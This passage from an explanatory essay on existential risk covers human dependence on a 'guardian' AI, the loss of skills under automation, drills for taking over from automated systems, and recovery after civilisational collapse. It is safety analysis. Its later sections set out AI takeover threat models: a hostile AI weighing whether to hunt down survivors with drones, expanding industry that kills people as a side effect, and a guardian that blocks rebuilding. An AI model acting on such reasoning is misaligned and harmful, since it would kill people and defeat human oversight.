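Such a change can happen without anyone planning it. Companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors have done so, and governments because they fear falling behind other countries. Meanwhile the economy may grow and crime may fall, so most people see little reason to object.

Trying to fix one problem can make another worse. If AI took most jobs, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then rely on the government for money, and it would no longer need them to fund it. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Oversight boards might survive, but their members might need other AIs to explain the decisions they were overseeing.

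This argument is about many AI systems spreading through competition. A guardian with no rival would face less competitive pressure, but people would depend on it at least as much. A government that relied on the guardian for policing, disease monitoring and legal advice could not easily side with an inspector against it.

A good record would make a slow failure even harder to notice. Suppose the inspectors and the guardian disagree about 100 decisions a year, and the guardian proves right about 98 of them. Officials would sensibly learn to side with the guardian every time. Its record could later slip to 80 out of 100 without their knowing, unless someone was still checking who had been right.

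Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence directly, for example by tracking the share of major business decisions that AI makes, the amount of money it spends unsupervised, and how complicated laws have become. Planners watching a guardian could also track how often people overrule it and how often those people turn out to be right. As remedies, Kulveit and colleagues consider legal requirements for human oversight and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because each limit gives up some of AI's benefits, which gives people a reason to get around it.

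In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues' account of a steady decline leaves out too much human resistance. He points out that its feedback loops only make matters worse. He thinks real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise, so he expects conflict, reversals and sudden changes of direction.

This is a fair criticism of any prediction that people will do nothing. It is less reassuring about a guardian, whose decline might have no visible victims until it failed to stop a catastrophe. Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right, and gives the example of a bank run, in which a rumour can ruin a sound bank. People might turn against a guardian that was working well, or go on trusting one that was failing. If protesters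 removed the guardian, they would still need people who could do its work.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

The Ukrainian attack shows that people can sometimes take over quickly from a failed control system. At about 3.30 p.m., operators at one electricity company saw their cursors moving on their own. Attackers were opening circuit breakers remotely. They cut off more than 50 substations at three companies, and about 225,000 customers lost power.

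The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They wiped computers, disabled the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers, and jammed a call centre with thousands of calls. Engineers drove to the substations, worked the equipment by hand, and restored the supply within six hours. More than two months later, the companies were still running the substations manually, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

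This worked partly because the equipment was old. E&E News reported that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls and that the crews knew where to drive and which breakers to look for. The crews also had plenty of practice. *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, a retrospective by the security company Dragos, credits operators who already knew what to do when lightning or a broken part caused a failure. Kessler (2016) notes in *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* that Ukrainian customers routinely lost power, especially in winter.

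A guardian that worked well would take this practice away from human crews, because each fault it prevented or repaired would be one fewer for them to learn from. A company that had not needed its manual controls for 20 years might also remove them to save money.

This was also a fairly easy case. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the national power system as low, because the blackout was short and affected a small share of the country's customers. The attackers did little lasting damage to the grid. Dragos warns against treating the six-hour recovery as a defensive success, since nobody had planned for an enemy operating the controls.

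Hospitals have gone back to manual work for much longer. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Ireland's public health service to shut down its computers across the country. Staff used pen and paper and cancelled many appointments, and fully restoring the systems took about four months. Doctors lost access to their records but could still examine patients and decide on treatment. Hospitals that relied on a guardian for diagnoses would have lost much more.

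### Skills that fade when people stop using them

There is some evidence that doctors can lose skills after only a few months of working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found just one study that tested this directly. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI that points out possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

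The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a likely range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres wide:

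| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI clearly helped only the less experienced group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that group performed about as well without AI at the end as at the beginning. Across both groups, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

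The difference in timing may explain the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain lost skill once they stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI much, since it did not improve their results. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

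Airline pilots have relied on automation for far longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator. Their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even though only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off.

The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking the computers usually did for them. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

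The researchers also secretly switched off the warnings for faulty instruments. When the altimeter began to give false readings, every pilot said that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots followed them until an alarm warned that the plane was about to stall.

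These results are worrying because the skills that had weakened, keeping track of a situation and working out which instrument to believe, are the ones that someone supervising a guardian would need most. Pilots who reported more wandering thoughts also made more navigation errors. This correlation among 16 pilots cannot show which caused which, but Casner and colleagues note growing evidence that people struggle to pay attention to an automatic system that seldom fails.

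Physical skills can also fade somewhat without practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that their accuracy varied with their practice and training. Long-haul pilots get less practice because they make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily.

### Skills that nobody ever learned

Practice can restore a faded skill only if the person once had it. Casner and colleagues say their encouraging result about handling the controls assumes that pilots had once mastered them. All 16 pilots in the study had trained extensively without an autopilot. A pilot who had used one since the first lesson might do much worse.

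*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking a simulated AI for help, and then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, while those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. How often people asked made no clear difference after the researchers adjusted for starting ability and independent effort. The harm seems to come from letting the AI replace one's own thinking, so a student who tries first and asks later may still learn. But participants chose when to ask, and solving puzzles in an experiment is very different from years of professional training.

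Nobody has good evidence on what happens over those years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that AI reliably improves people's work while they use it. However, the datasets that record millions of uses don't measure learning, and the experiments that do have at most about a thousand participants. The paper adds that automatic grading removes the human teacher who might have noticed that students were not learning.

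People might stop learning a job before the guardian can do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect students and employers to invest less in any skill that they think AI will soon replace. The resulting shortage of skilled people becomes another reason to use AI.

Retirement would also remove the people who had worked without a guardian. Suppose careers last 40 years and a profession has equal numbers of people at every stage. Twenty years after a guardian takes over, only half of the workforce would ever have done the job without it, and only a quarter would have had at least ten years' experience before it took over. After 30 years, nobody with that much experience would still be working, and after 40 years, nobody in the workforce would have done the job without the guardian. Retired experts could teach for a while, but by then they would not have used their skills for decades.

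After a guardian had worked well for several decades, most of the missing skills would therefore be ones that nobody had learned, so a refresher course would not restore them. R in the formula above might grow from months to many years, because the first new experts would have to learn from books and their own mistakes. Some of the guardian's tasks would be even harder to take over because no human had ever done them. People have monitored diseases and tracked asteroids, but never checked every laboratory on Earth at once.

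The obvious remedy is to keep some people doing the work. A health service could have a tenth of its doctors train and practise without the guardian, and could send them some patients. Those patients might get worse care, so the service would have to persuade them to accept it or limit the scheme to less serious illnesses. Countries that kept many people in practice would also be paying for work the guardian could do almost free, and after 30 safe years a finance minister would probably want to cut the spending.

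### What a useful drill would measure

People need to be tested on taking over, because a certificate or a written plan cannot show that they could do it. The simulator test of the 747 pilots is a good model because the researchers turned off the automation, introduced faults without warning and graded the results against fixed limits. Most drills should use simulations, since mistakes could kill real patients.

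Exercises should use different faults each time. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than those who had not, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. E-ISAC and SANS advise electricity companies to train for varied scenarios because attackers adapt. Some exercises should include false information from the guardian. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation.

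Planners could tell faded skills from missing ones by testing the same people twice, on their first day without the guardian and again after a month of practice. Scores that recovered quickly would suggest the skills had only faded. If scores stayed low, people would need full training, and planners should assume it would take years for them to take over the guardian's work. Planners should report younger staff's scores separately, because a few veterans could make a whole team look capable until they retired.

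A drill also has to be large enough to detect a partial loss of skill. The Norwegian researchers planned for 1,376 colonoscopies in each phase to have a good chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. A hospital that tried 30 cases without AI could discover that its doctors were helpless, but it could easily miss a loss as large as the one in Poland. The drill has to be long enough too, because a team that copes for six hours may not last the two months that Ukrainian crews spent operating substations by hand.

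Finally, a drill should test whether people can act on evidence that the guardian has made a serious mistake. Organisers could give an oversight board such evidence and time how long the board took to reach a decision and have people carry it out without the guardian's help. In some exercises the evidence should be wrong, so that a board could not pass by overruling the guardian every time. If the board always sided with the guardian, or needed the guardian to tell it whether the evidence was sound, better-trained inspectors would make little difference.

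## Whether survivors could rebuild

If people act too late and a catastrophe kills most of humanity, the last layer of defence is resilience, which requires that some people survive and that they or their descendants rebuild an industrial society. The catastrophe would still be existential if they never rebuilt.

### Why some people would probably survive

In a 2020 study of civilisational collapse, Luisa Rodriguez considers catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of the world's population. In each case she supposes that industrial farming, power, water systems and governments then stop working almost everywhere for more than six months. Her estimates of whether humanity would die out within about a generation range from "exceedingly unlikely" in the mildest case to "fairly unlikely" in the worst, which leaves 800,000 people alive. She thinks extinction would become more likely than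 not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

The survivors would start with whatever was left in shops, warehouses and fuel tanks. Rodriguez roughly estimates that these supplies would last several billion people up to a year, but could last a much smaller population a decade. That would give people time to learn to farm and fish. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, but others would have a lot to learn, including how to survive in their local environment. The Franklin expedition's more than 100 men died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years.

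Her main reason for optimism is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 3,000

With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance that every group dies out is 45 per cent, but this assumes that each group would almost certainly lose everyone, which is much harder to believe of groups that large. A single surviving group might be enough, since Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth at 100 to 1,000 people. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

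The weakness in relying on many groups of survivors is that they may not fail independently. Extra groups, like backup AIs, give little protection against a common cause, such as a persistent pathogen that reaches all of them.

### Recoveries from very large losses

The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of Europeans and about a tenth of the world's population, according to A Happier World, a video series. Morris (2017), in *Plagues and Socioeconomic Collapse*, puts the toll higher, at a third to a half of people in China, the Middle East and Europe. European technology survived with little lasting damage. By one account, wages more than doubled over the following century because each worker had more land, though the economist Gregory Clark finds the gains were short-lived.

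Hiroshima lost perhaps 140,000 people to the atomic bomb and its effects by the end of 1945. Estimates of its population before the bombing range from 255,000 to 343,000, and by 1955 it had reached 357,000. These population figures come from the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Rome took much longer to recover. According to the same notes, the ancient city had about a million inhabitants at its peak and did not pass that number again until the 1930s.

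Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help it rebuild. Survivors of a global collapse would be closer to the position of Rome, which had lost the empire that fed it. When medieval Europe lost half its people, the survivors were mostly farmers and did not rely on a power grid that those deaths could shut down.

MacAskill cites Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global catastrophes, who points out that if 99 per cent of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly the world population in 2500 BC. Civilisations existed then, so a population that small can sustain one. But MacAskill notes that shrinking to a given size is different from growing through it. As an analogy, he says he was healthy at 20 kilograms when he was six, but would die if he weighed that now.

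### How long rebuilding might take

In the worst case, survivors would lose farming as well as industry. People in several separate regions invented farming within about 5,000 years of one another, once the climate had settled after the last glacial period, which suggests that survivors could invent it again. Whether they could industrialize again is harder to judge, because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think Rome or Song dynasty China came close to industrializing, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

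In a rough draft on technological stagnation, written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez tries to estimate how long industry would take to appear after farming if history ran again. Her best guess for the average is 10,000 years, because that is about how long it actually took. If Britain was lucky, and only one history in ten would have industrialised that soon, the average would be about 90,000 years.

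She then estimates how much faster a second attempt would be:

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but useful ruins | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

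Finally, she asks whether a natural disaster would wipe people out first. Her results fit a simple race between two events that each happen at a constant average rate:

chance of recovery = 1 / (1 + μT)

Here μ is the yearly risk of natural extinction and T is the average number of years needed to rebuild. The survival of the genus *Homo* implies an upper limit on μ of 1 in 870,000. At that limit, if rebuilding takes 30,000 years on average, the chance of rebuilding before natural extinction is 97 per cent. With the shortest rebuilding time, it is 99.99 per cent.

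That range looks more precise than it is. The largest speed-up comes from institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that speed-up, recovery could be up to nine times faster than the first time or take almost twice as long, and the lowest estimate would fall from 97 to about 84 per cent. Using the near-certain upper limit on natural risk, 1 in 14,000 a year, would alone reduce the lowest estimate to 32 per cent.

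The calculation also leaves out human-made dangers. If leftover weapons or pathogens carried a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction, and rebuilding took 1,000 years on average, the chance of recovery would be about 50 per cent. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong. She has since come to think lasting stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for many thousands of years.

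### What could stop a recovery

Survivors would find fewer easily extracted resources than their ancestors did. Miners have already taken most of the sulphur from accessible volcanic deposits, so survivors would have to extract it from pyrite, which takes more chemistry. Metals would be less of a problem because abandoned cities would be full of scrap.

Coal is probably the most important resource. In 2010 the coal left in the world's surface mines held about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than people got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. That is enough for one more industrialisation, and charcoal could supplement it. But people are still burning coal, and there might be little left for a third attempt. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* describes this danger of using up whatever is easiest to reach.

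Some practical skills could disappear even if people remembered the theory behind them. Most learners are slightly worse than their teachers, and a small population has few exceptional learners to make up the loss. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its people gradually stopped eating fish and making bone tools, the last of which date from about 3,500 years ago. A scattered population of a few thousand might lose surgery or metalworking in the same way. Trade between groups would help, but people who feared infection might avoid one another.

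A second disaster could also strike while survivors were still weak. If an eruption of Tambora's size occurs once every 625 years, they would face about six during a recovery lasting 3,700 years. A farming village with a year's stored grain might not survive three bad harvests. Rodriguez's extinction study deliberately excludes second catastrophes, so her low estimates do not account for this risk.

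Survivors could also rebuild industry under much worse governments. Rodriguez expects armed groups to seize food after a collapse, and the people who controlled it might become the new rulers. MacAskill cites Belfield's work on the concern that future technology could make totalitarian rule last much longer. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute calls the fate of survivors perhaps the largest uncertainty in its field, because a catastrophe could do permanent damage without killing everyone.

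Bad government might slow recovery too. *No Place to Hide?* reports that societies with broad political participation coped better with a severe cold period in the sixth century. That evidence is only suggestive, since those societies may have had other advantages.

### Which catastrophes a refuge would help with

A refuge is a place built to keep people alive through a catastrophe and help them recover afterwards. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) points out that building one helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then aid recovery in a way that people outside cannot.

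He thinks few known threats meet the last two conditions. A runaway AI is an "overkill" threat because it could probably destroy any survivors in their shelters. Earthquakes and hurricanes do too little damage for humanity to need a refuge. Climate change and nearby exploding stars could damage the environment for longer than anyone could stay in a shelter.

The case for refuges is stronger for engineered pandemics, but other people might survive those anyway. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live in remote places, and submarine crews can stay underwater for over 90 days. After a nuclear winter or a collapse of government, a refuge's food would be a tiny fraction of what was left elsewhere. Its advantage would be having food, tools and skilled people in one place, where nobody had to fight for them. Beckstead suspects that ordinary biosecurity and better food plans would do more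 good than refuges.

In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) are more hopeful. They argue that refuges could keep some people alive through many catastrophes and let them rebuild. The disagreement is largely about whether a refuge would add anything beyond what survivors outside it could do.

Beckstead leaves out slow cultural changes, such as the rise of a totalitarian regime, because a shelter would not help much with them. He also leaves out combinations of catastrophes, which are very unlikely if the catastrophes are independent. But they might not be independent after a guardian AI failed, because one outage could stop both food deliveries and disease monitoring. A refuge might therefore be worth more than his analysis suggests.

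### Islands as refuges

Whole countries could serve as refuges. *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* later scored islands from 0 to 1 on 14 measures and put Australia first with 0.71, ahead of New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58.

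Boyd and Wilson also studied which islands could feed themselves if soot or volcanic particles blocked sunlight. In the preprint's most severe nuclear winter scenario, only five of 38 islands could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia could feed another 85 million people.

Survivors would need more than food to keep an industrial society running. New Zealand has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its refined fuel. Lorries carry almost all its food, and the country also depends on foreign tyres, lubricants and spare parts. Boyd and Wilson think it could fall back to eighteenth-century farming if trade stopped. They admit that earlier work on refuges, including their own, may have paid too little attention to trade. They disagree with the philosopher Toby Ord, who found it hard to see why New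 Zealand would not keep most of its technology.

The pandemic rankings assess whether islands could keep out a disease, and the food study assesses whether they could grow food in the dark. Neither covers both problems, and each concentrates on a threat that distance or the surrounding ocean can weaken. Neither ranking measures protection from a hostile AI, and the sea would offer little protection against one that already controlled ships, aircraft and satellites.

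### When a hostile AI would bother with survivors

After an outage, nobody would be trying to prevent a recovery. The guardian's buildings and machines might still be there, and engineers could get some of them working. But Rodriguez's optimism depends on the world's huge number of subsistence farmers. If the guardian had fed everyone for 50 years and only 10,000 people could still live off the land, the number of survivors could fall in the range where she thinks extinction is more likely than not.

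In a hostile failure, survivors would also have to avoid an AI that could search for them. The chance of every group dying out could then be far higher than the 1 in 3,000 calculated above, because the same AI would be hunting all of them. In RAND's extinction study, isolated communities were the main obstacle to killing everyone with pathogens, but an AI could send drones after them.

It might not think this worth the trouble. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article by AISafety.info, considers the argument that an AI would ignore remote people because they posed no threat, at least until they began to rebuild. An AI would have reason to search when

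r × L > c

where r is the chance that a group would eventually harm the AI's plans, L is how much it would lose, and c is the cost of finding and removing the group. For a fishing village without electricity, r is close to zero. It rises once the village builds radios and factories, which are also easier to detect. For a former guardian, c might be tiny because it would already have cameras and robots everywhere. Survivors might therefore be safe only for as long as they did not rebuild.

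Survivors might not be safe for long even if the AI ignored them. AISafety.info argues that an AI's industry could keep growing until it had used the land, blocked the sunlight or overheated the planet, killing people as a side effect. If its factories covered a thousandth of the Earth's land and doubled in area every year, they would cover all of it within ten years. Even if they doubled only once every ten years, this would take a century, which is as long as the fastest recovery in Rodriguez's estimates.

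This conclusion assumes that the AI wants unlimited growth and does not care about people at all. AISafety.info says people could survive if someone stopped the takeover partway, or if the AI cared about them even slightly. A guardian that had misunderstood its instructions might want to keep everyone alive but prevent all dangerous technology. It would have no reason to kill the survivors, but it would destroy any laboratory they built.

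A slow failure could lead to either situation. If the guardian's protection had decayed but its goals had not changed, survivors would be free to rebuild after a catastrophe it failed to stop. If its goals had also drifted, it might still be there to stop them from rebuilding.

### Meeting the same threats again

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that recovery has no standard definition, and proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which it could cause its own collapse. A civilisation that recovered in this sense would be back at the start of the dangerous period, and would still have to survive the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and perhaps another superintelligence.

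A first collapse would also be evidence that such periods are more dangerous than people had thought. MacAskill's notes give a simplified example. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that the chance of collapse in a century is 1 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is really 40 per cent. Their overall estimate is about 5 per cent. If civilisation then collapses, they should become 82 per cent confident in the pessimistic view, which raises their estimate for a second collapse to

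0.18 × 1% + 0.82 × 40% ≈ 33%

Even if the chance of recovery were 97 per cent, the chance of recovering and then avoiding another collapse over the next century would be only about 65 per cent (0.97 × 0.67). MacAskill says more realistic starting beliefs would produce a smaller change.

If the story were passed down, the survivors' descendants would know what had gone wrong. They might refuse to build another defender, or build one that people could switch off. But Rodriguez doubts that every group would give up a useful technology for centuries, and a single group that kept pursuing it would be enough to bring the danger back.
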